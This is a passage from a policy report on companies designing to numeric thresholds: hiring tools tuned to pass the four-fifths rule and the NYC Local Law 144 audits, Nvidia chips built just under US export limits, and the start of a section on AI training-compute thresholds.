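Raghavan and Kim agree that developers who use the ratio to ensure compliance misunderstand the law. They add that the agencies designed the ratio to review decisions an employer has already made. A developer that uses it as a target while building a model has an incentive to game it, and may ignore information about errors and job performance that better shows whether the model is fair.

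The ratio is still useful as a first screen. In 1978 the EEOC faced an estimated load of up to 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to choose among them. Calculating the ratio takes only four numbers, and a very low one from a large employer is a sensible place to start. Watkins and Chen observe that statistical expertise and computing were scarce then but are not now, so there is little excuse for stopping at the ratio. It remains useful alongside a significance test because it shows how large a gap is, while the test mainly shows whether chance could explain it.

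### Federal status in 2026

The EEOC took much the same view of AI in its 2023 guidance on hiring software. The guidance covered products such as video-interview software that evaluates facial expressions and tests that score an applicant's "job fit". The agency repeated that the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb, was not always appropriate and could not replace a test of statistical significance. It removed the document from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

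In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Guidelines, unconstitutional. It reasoned that nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it.

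The opinion mainly challenges the Guidelines' duty to validate and does not discuss the 0.8 cutoff. It reads Title VII as requiring an employer to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and it treats aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. If courts accepted this, falling below 0.8 would have much milder consequences for an employer, and employers would have less reason to game the ratio or to remove real barriers. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable.

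Federal agencies then acted somewhat inconsistently. On June 24, 2026, the White House's regulatory office renewed approval for the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). About a week later, the EEOC announced plans to rescind those requirements along with the rest of the Guidelines. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the EEOC split the work into two rulemakings, listing the interpretive part, which contains the four-fifths rule, at the final-rule stage and the record-keeping part at the proposal stage. OPM, the government's personnel agency, also removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations as of July 31, which has little direct effect on private employers.

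Law360 reported that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. The Guidelines remain in force until the agency completes the rescission. Losing the record-keeping rules could matter as much as losing the four-fifths cutoff, because they require employers to keep the data needed to calculate the ratio.

Rescinding the Guidelines would leave Title VII in place, and the law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* points out that only Congress or the Supreme Court can end disparate-impact liability under it. State and local rules would also survive, including New York City's law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts four states that have recently written disparate impact, the Guidelines or both into their own law. One is California, where the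 80% figure began. It adopted the Guidelines in its employment rules, effective October 2025.

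## How hiring tools are built to pass the four-fifths rule

Raghavan and Kim point out that software developers now use the four-fifths rule, a test of past hiring decisions, as a target when they build new tools. An employer reviewing last year's hiring has one set of results to report, but a developer can keep changing a tool until it passes.

### Building to the ratio

Many of these tools score applicants by how closely they resemble employees who have done well. In an example from Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a developer gives a machine-learning program the résumés of current employees along with their sales figures. The program finds the words that successful employees tended to use and scores new résumés on those words. If most of the successful employees were men, it may favour words more common on men's résumés.

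Raghavan and Kim describe how developers often deal with the resulting gap:

1. Train a scoring model on data about past employees.
2. Run it on a test sample of people whose sex and race are known, and compare the groups' selection rates.
3. If the gap is too wide, remove the inputs that contribute to it.
4. Rebuild the model, test it again, and repeat until it passes.

Some developers reduce an input's weight instead of removing it. Suppose a developer tests a tool for sales jobs on 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

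| Version | Change | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 500 | 360 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Drops years of unbroken employment | 490 | 380 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Halves the weight of membership in sports teams | 480 | 400 | 0.83 |

The developer stops at version 3. Dropping unbroken employment may have removed an unfair penalty on women who took time off to raise children. It may also have discarded useful information about who would stay in the job, and the ratio rises by the same amount either way.

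A developer can also automate the search by setting the learning program to find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. If raising the ratio lowers accuracy, that model's ratio will usually be almost exactly 0.8. Even if the test sample is typical of future applicants, such a model has roughly an even chance of falling below 0.8 on the next sample.

The most direct way to equalise selection rates would be to rank men and women separately and pass the same share of each. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) explains why vendors avoid this. The US Employment Service once reported scores on a widely used aptitude test as percentiles within each ethnic group, but the Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 and Congress banned it in 1991. Vendors therefore use data on race and sex while building a model, but the finished model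 does not take either as an input. Removing inputs to equalise selection rates can make the model less accurate, because it can scramble the order of candidates within each group, which separate rankings would preserve.

Passing the four-fifths rule also helps an employer avoid questions about whether the tool works. The federal guidelines then require no validation study, so Raghavan and colleagues suggest that validating the tool becomes a business decision. Passing doesn't show that the tool works, because the ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picks applicants at random will pass easily, given enough applicants.

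### Passing in the test sample and failing in use

Whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule depends on the people in the sample. Suppose version 3 gives heavy credit for sales experience, passing 60% of applicants who have it and 20% of those who don't, regardless of sex. In the test sample, 700 of the men and 500 of the women have sales experience. At one employer that buys the tool, only 300 of the 1,000 women who apply have it.

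| Sample | Men with experience | Men passed | Women with experience | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test sample | 700 of 1,000 | 480 | 500 of 1,000 | 400 | 0.83 |
| Employer's applicants | 700 of 1,000 | 480 | 300 of 1,000 | 320 | 0.67 |
| Employer's applicants plus 300 experienced women | 700 of 1,000 | 480 | 600 of 1,300 | 500 | 0.80 |

The tool is the same in every row. The developer's sample has the right number of women, but its work histories don't match those of the real applicants. Raghavan and Kim point out that a sample has to match the real applicants in every respect that affects the score. They add that a model might pass in New York City and fail in Atlanta or Phoenix, or fail in New York a few years later. A vendor that sells one tool to many employers therefore cannot truthfully promise that it passes everywhere.

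Raghavan and Kim warn about the form of gaming in the last row. A developer worried about its tool's ratio adds well-qualified women to the test data until the tool passes, which does nothing for the employer's real applicants. A regulator could try to prevent this by supplying a standard test sample, but a tool that scores video interviews needs videos, and one that scores questionnaires needs answers to its own questions, so the regulator might have to collect new data for every product.

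### Choosing the luckiest model

A developer can also get a misleading pass without altering the data. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes how this can happen when someone compares many models and picks the one that looks least discriminatory in a particular sample. Some of that model's apparent fairness may be luck, and may disappear when the model is used on new people. The paper calls this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the statistically significant ones. It reviews evidence of d-hacking from computer science and demonstrates it in new experiments. Developers can d-hack deliberately, but they can also do it by accident while sincerely looking for the fairest model.

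Suppose each of a vendor's models truly passes 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76. On a test sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each model has about a 16% chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. If the vendor tests ten models, each on a new sample of that size, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is about 82%. The chance would be lower if the models were tested on the same people, because they would tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Smaller samples make a lucky result more likely. With 100 men and 100 women, a single model has about a 38% chance of reaching 0.8.

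Testing the chosen model again on people whose data was not used to choose it would usually expose the problem. Black and colleagues argue that regulators should require developers to measure and reduce bias, and should also specify methods that make fairness results hold up on new data.

Developers can also choose which fairness metrics to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) uses its title to mean reporting the metrics a system satisfies and suppressing the ones it fails. For example, a hiring vendor could advertise a passing impact ratio without disclosing that its tool predicts women's performance much less accurately than men's.

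### What vendors say, and an audit of one of them

Vendors have been fairly open about designing their tools to meet the four-fifths ratio. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues identified 18 of 322 recruitment companies that sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants, and read everything on their websites. Fifteen mentioned bias, seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact, and three (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. HireVue and pymetrics described removing or downweighting inputs correlated with race or sex when a model showed adverse impact, and said this could greatly reduce the impact with little loss of accuracy.

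HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics published much less on their websites about how well their scores predicted job performance than about how they dealt with the four-fifths ratio. Raghavan and colleagues list no validation information for 13 of the 18 vendors they studied, including HireVue and PredictiveHire, and only a small case study for pymetrics. The companies may have done more validation in private, and their practices may have changed since 2019.

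Outsiders have examined one of these companies, pymetrics, much more closely. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had access to its source code and data for their audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Applicants to a pymetrics client play twelve games based on psychological studies, and a model compares their play with that of the client's best employees. Pymetrics trains the model on 50 to 100 of those employees and a comparison group from its database of more than two million players.

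To test for adverse impact, pymetrics runs the model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 players who have volunteered their race and sex. It searches for a combination of inputs that predicts well and shows little bias. It then checks the ratio of groups' pass rates at two passing scores, the 50th and 70th percentiles, and says it deploys no model that falls below 0.8 at either. If it can't find a model that passes, it abandons the attempt.

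The audit confirmed that the software worked as pymetrics said and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and deliberate tampering. Four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The software is the clearest documented case of a hiring tool designed to meet a numeric cutoff, and pymetrics presented this as a selling point.

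The audit is much weaker evidence about what happened to job applicants, because it covered only the tests run before deployment. Pymetrics draws the bias group from a database of players from many countries and industries, with an equal share for each demographic group. An employer's applicants could differ from that group, as they did in the sales example. The company said it kept testing its models on real applicants after deployment, but Wilson and colleagues did not examine those results.

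### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion to have the tools independently audited every year. These employers must post a summary with each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and tell applicants that they use them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.5.

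This makes the law something like a natural experiment in measuring the ratio without consequences. The experiment is imperfect because discrimination law still applied, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing the employer.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-wage work.

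Employers that published no audit had not necessarily broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 50% of the weight in each decision and the interview 30% must publish an audit, but one that uses the same tool and gives each 40% need not. Outsiders cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which could reduce discrimination or increase it, depending on how fair its human recruiters are.

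In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but they could not establish why.

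Employers have a financial reason to hold back bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. If withholding explains the pattern, the 2% figure mostly reflects which audits employers chose to publish rather than how many tools have an adverse impact.

### What the published audits measure

A larger study found more low ratios. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because an audit can contain up to 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and every combination of them. If each ratio had an independent 2% chance of being below 0.8, nearly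 40% of audits with all 23 ratios would have at least one below 0.8.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a poor result at one of them. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.60, and 450 of 900 men and 430 of 900 women across nine others. The pooled ratio is 0.92, and all ten employers can post it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, which had probably drawn on the same analyses of HireVue tools. The law allows this, but a reader cannot tell how the tool performs at any one company.

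For tools that produce scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever passing score the employer uses. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 130 of them are men, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.54.

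Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, as they did in 16% of the reports. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every large group nearly the same selection rate, so the resulting ratio has nothing to do with the tool.

Missing data affected far more audits. In 83% of them, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

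selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Both limits assume that all the unidentified applicants belong to the group in question. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known Black applicants, the top group's rate is 50%, and 50 applicants are unidentified. The published ratio is 0.90, but the true one could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. By this method, the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. That is a worst case, since the unidentified applicants are unlikely to share one background. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

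Some of these problems may come from honest confusion. The rules define the ratio so that it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

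The city has done little to correct any of this. Its consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they wrote. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's review covered July 2023 to June 2025. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, as reported in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts these audits itself and would gain business from stricter enforcement.)

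### Telling gaming from real improvement

Building to the ratio can make hiring fairer. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they treat different groups. If versions 1 and 3 of the sales tool predict sales equally well, version 1 turns away 40 more women in every thousand than version 3 for no benefit, and a developer that never calculated the ratio might not notice. Calculating the ratio can also help developers find bias that accuracy tests miss. If managers have underrated women for years, a model that accurately predicts their ratings will underrate women too.

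Disparate-impact law encourages this search, because an employer can lose a case by refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Finding one used to be slow and expensive. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that because software can now do it cheaply, an employer that doesn't try may be taking a legal risk. On this view, pymetrics was doing what the law calls for.

The argument depends on the improvement reaching real applicants, so the best evidence would be each employer's own ratio after deployment, at the passing score it uses. A record of every model the developer tried and every sample it used would show how much of the improvement could be due to luck. Raghavan and Kim would also have developers report three things before deployment: how accurate the tool is overall, how accurate it is for each group, and whether people with the same score perform equally well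 regardless of group. They want these checks early because an employer never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A tool that raises its ratio by choosing women almost at random would fail the check on accuracy for each group.

A developer that only wants to avoid scrutiny has no reason to replace a model at 0.81 with an equally accurate one at 0.90, though a developer looking for the least discriminatory model would. Pymetrics says it deploys the best-performing model that meets its fairness criteria, so it would choose a model at 0.81 over a slightly less accurate one at 0.95. That choice is defensible, but it treats 0.8 as good enough.

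If developers stopped adjusting their tools once they reached the cutoff, ratios across many tools would bunch just above 0.8. Withholding bad audits would instead leave too few ratios below 0.8, with no excess above it. Gerchick and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could look for both patterns, although pooling and missing demographic data would make them harder to detect.

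## Chips designed to fall just under export limits

Chip export controls provide much clearer evidence than hiring audits do that companies design products to fit a cutoff, partly because chip specifications are public. The US government has also changed its limits several times since 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly released new chips for China that fall within the latest ones.

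| Date | What the US limited | Nvidia's chip | Its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfers between chips of 600 GB/s, for chips above a set speed | A800 | 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density, with TPP cutoffs at 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800 | H20 | TPP of 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and transfers between chips | RTX 6000D | 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, against a reported limit of 1,400 |
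| January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | No new chip, because the policy covers only chips already on sale | |
| November 2026 | Remote use of more than 12 million TPP at a data centre | No new chip, because the limit applies to many chips together | |

### A slower link between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set the first limits in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the speed measure now called TPP and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100, which many companies then used to train AI models, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

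Nvidia could escape the rule by lowering either number. About a month later, Reuters reported that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could not have complied by using software that a customer could undo to lower the transfer rate, because the limit also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of its newer H100 with roughly half the transfer rate.

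The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results after each step. Suppose a step involves one second of calculation and 120 gigabytes of transfers. The transfers take 0.2 seconds on an A100 and 0.3 seconds on an A800, so each step takes 1.3 seconds instead of 1.2, and training takes about 8% longer. If engineers can get the chips to send one set of results while calculating the next, the A800 may train just as fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that overlapped transfers and calculation this way.

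American officials had already concluded that the limit was too easy to avoid. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the rule in October 2023, it said that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the chips, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the agency dropped the transfer limit, which Nvidia had designed its China chips around.

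### Processing speed and chip area

The 2023 rule kept the speed cutoff of 4,800 and made it sufficient by itself, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also added limits on performance density, measured as TPP per square millimetre of chip. A chip for data centres falls under the controls if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
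- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The rule is stricter for the more powerful of these chips. Exporters could ship the rest to China if they notified the agency and officials did not object within 25 days.

The density limits address what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "technical workarounds", in which a buyer replaces a few restricted chips with many smaller ones. If a chipmaker divided an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,000 into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of 2,000, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 7.5, so it would need a licence. Dividing the chip into four would, in theory, get around the rule, because each part would have a TPP of 1,500 and no density limit applies below 1,600.

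The agency also tightened the counting rule after companies complained that they could calculate a chip's speed in several ways. An exporter must use the theoretical peak, taken from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. If a chip handles numbers of different lengths, the exporter must use whichever length gives the highest TPP.

In November 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published specifications for three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists them as the fastest that Nvidia could export under the rules of January 2025, and describes them as mainly designed for export. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

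296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 cutoff. Because its TPP is above 1,600, it also has to stay under the performance density limit of 3.2. Dividing its TPP by its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9.

Nvidia brought out a fourth chip, the RTX 4090D, for people who play computer games. The rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia advertises the 4090D at 1,177 trillion AI operations a second, which would give a TPP of over 9,000. But that figure assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero, and the rule ignores this kind of shortcut. Without it, the speed is about 588.5 trillion:

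588.5 × 8 = 4,708

The same calculation gives 5,284 for the ordinary RTX 4090, so Nvidia got under the line by making the card 11% slower.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Nearest cutoff above it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 | 1.9% |

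Each of the four chips falls within 4% of a different cutoff. Four chips are a small sample, but their specifications are exact. All four were released for a single market within three months of the rule, which also suggests deliberate design.

The table also shows that marketing can determine whether a chip needs a licence. The 4090D has a density of 7.7, so it would need one if Nvidia sold it for data centres. A buyer could still put several of them in a server, although Nvidia would not have designed them for that.

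As a side effect, the density limit gave Nvidia a reason to use more silicon than it needed, much as Japan's fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a reason to build heavier cars. According to press reports, the H20 is built on the same piece of silicon as the H100, with many of the processing units disabled. The disabled units still count towards the chip's area. If Nvidia had fitted the working units onto a chip half the size, the density would have been about 5.8 and the H20 would have needed a licence.

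### What the H20 gave up and what it kept

The H20 has much less processing power than the H100, whose TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times the H20's. But the H20 has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. It also has the H100's full transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second, which the 2023 rule no longer limited.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, is especially important for running a model after training. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters and takes up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read all of it about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. Each read takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes only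 half a millisecond, so its slow processors make little difference. For a single user, the H20 would be about 19% faster than the H100, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its TPP.

The H100 does better with many users, because a chip can read the parameters once and then calculate everyone's next token. In this example, the H20's processors become the bottleneck at about 37 users and the H100's at about 300. The example leaves out the memory that each user's conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so processing speed matters far more. The technology news site Verdict describes the H20 as no match for Nvidia's best chips in training but suitable for running models.

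The 2023 cutoffs missed this because the government had chosen them with training in mind. Elsewhere in the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China wanted advanced chips for both "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses. TPP is a reasonable proxy for a chip's value in development but a poor one for deployment. The distinction has also become less clear since 2023, because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. The H20 is strong at this kind of generation.

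By January 2025, the controls also covered fast memory chips sold separately, with a limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that this limit did not apply to memory packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore ship the H20, which includes fast memory in the same package, without a licence, while a supplier selling similar memory on its own might need one.

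### Limits on bandwidth

In April 2025 the government began restricting chips by the specifications that Nvidia had not reduced in the H20. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between chips. Officials told the company that they were worried about Chinese supercomputers. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

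Because of the change, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and purchase commitments in the quarter ending 27 April, when its H20 sales were $4.6 billion. A product designed to fall just under a limit has few other buyers, so the company that makes it loses heavily if the limit changes.

Nvidia's next design had much less memory bandwidth. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company was preparing the RTX 6000D, with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below a limit of 1,400 set by the April restrictions. The evidence for that limit is weaker than for the 2023 cutoffs, which are public. Nvidia's description of the requirement to investors does not include the 1,400 figure, and the H20's bandwidth is nearly three times as high. If the report is right, the RTX 6000D was 0.14% below the limit, the narrowest margin of any chip Nvidia designed for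 China.

But the redesign also gave up much more of the performance the government wanted to limit. The RTX 6000D could read through the 70-gigabyte model only about 20 times a second, compared with 57 for the H20. Reuters reported in September that large Chinese technology companies had shown little interest in it. Designing chips to fall just under a limit undermines a rule's purpose less when the limit applies to the specification that buyers value.

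In July 2025, three months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### A line drawn around existing chips

According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. The January 2026 rule put this into effect with a cutoff of 21,000 TPP.

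The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,912. That is 0.4% below the cutoff, closer than any of the four chips from 2023. But the chip went on sale more than a year before the rule, so AMD did not design it to fit. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the MI325X and H200 as examples of what the new policy covers, so officials probably chose a round number just above the faster of the two. A chip just below a cutoff is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless the cutoff is known to have come first.

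The 2026 rule also leaves little room for another chip made just for China. It covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the agency published it. The exporter must show that the total TPP of the chips it sends to China is no more than half the total it has shipped to American customers in the same product. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, which would make it harder to adjust a chip unnoticed.

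The rule's definition of memory bandwidth leaves a theoretical loophole. An exporter can leave out memory that a chip reaches over its links to other chips if the exporter counts that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth, for which the rule sets no cutoff. A chipmaker could move some memory behind such a link to lower the chip's memory bandwidth under the rule, but officials would see the interconnect figure in the application.

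Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the new policy in an agency statement. He argued that export controls should change with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had stopped Nvidia from selling nine months earlier.

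### Computing from a distance

A Chinese company can also avoid the export limits by renting chips in another country. One company warned the Bureau of Industry and Security about this in its comments on the 2022 rule. The agency replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters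 or parent company is in China or certain other countries. Data centres already above the line have 90 days to get a licence.

Twelve million TPP is the combined score of about 758 H200s. A customer could try to stay under this limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres, so the rule adds together "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. Ten unlinked data centres would each have their own allowance. Splitting the chips this way would make it hard to train one large model, but would matter much less for running copies of a finished model.

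On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether the government might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and following it could make the rule easier to enforce. It also shows how quickly companies may have to consider a new threshold when arranging their business. It is too early to know whether data centres will cluster below 12 million.

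Smuggling is a different problem, because a smuggler breaks the rule instead of designing a product to satisfy it.

### Gaming or compliance

American officials objected to the redesigns. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence conference in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and the chip let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. Nvidia responded that it was following the government's clear guidelines and working to offer products that complied with them.

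Nvidia's position has support in the rule itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had replaced the old speed calculation with "clear, objective criteria", so that companies could work out for themselves which chips needed a licence. A company that designs a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to meet those criteria is using them as intended. If the government thought such a chip was too dangerous, it could have set the cutoff at 2,000. It also didn't act quickly on Raimondo's threat. Nvidia launched the H20 in 2024, and the licence requirement came more than a year after her warning.

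A lower limit would also have had drawbacks. CSET notes that the 2023 rule already covered many chips besides those needed to train the most advanced models, including powerful gaming chips. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned that tighter controls would push foreign manufacturers to stop using American parts in their products. If a chip under the limit keeps Chinese customers buying from an American company without giving them much military advantage, the government may have wanted such sales.

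The argument for calling the redesigns gaming is that the controls exist to slow China's military use of AI, and a chip that stays just as useful for that purpose defeats them. Whether the redesigns did this depends on the chip:

- The A800 is the clearest case of gaming. Nvidia lowered one specification, kept the processing speed, and left a chip that was nearly as good for training. The same is true of the H800.
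- The RTX 4090D is close to gaming too, as it lost only 11% of its speed, though it was never a data-centre chip.
- The H20 is a mixed case. It is far worse than the H100 for training and as good or better for some uses of a finished model.
- The RTX 6000D looks most like real compliance, because it gave up about two-thirds of the H20's memory bandwidth.

None of these judgements implies that Nvidia broke the law, and all of them could change. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware controls are futile partly because Chinese developers keep finding ways to get more out of chips that need no licence. It recommends that the United States track the software and techniques those developers publish. Better software could make the H20 more useful for training than it was in 2024 without changing its TPP, so any reduction in risk from the chip's weaker design could shrink after it is installed.

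The government's aims have also shifted. It allowed sales of the H20 to China in 2024, stopped them in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and opened the way for a much faster chip in January 2026. The H20 stayed the same throughout, so these reversals reflect changing views about how much Chinese computing power the United States should accept. Nvidia could design a chip to fit a published TPP limit, but it had no comparable way to design for a policy still under negotiation.

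## How training compute is counted against legal thresholds

Legal thresholds for AI models apply to the total number of operations used in training. The EU's cutoff is 10^25 operations, which would take one Nvidia A100 running at full speed about a thousand years, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Developers often don't disclose the total. Chip export limits apply to speed instead, which anyone can check against a chip's published specifications.

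### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), after earlier papers had proposed them and the United States had adopted one. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute predict data more accurately. More accurate models tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also rely on them more, so any failure does more harm. The link between compute and harm weakens at each step, and they call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

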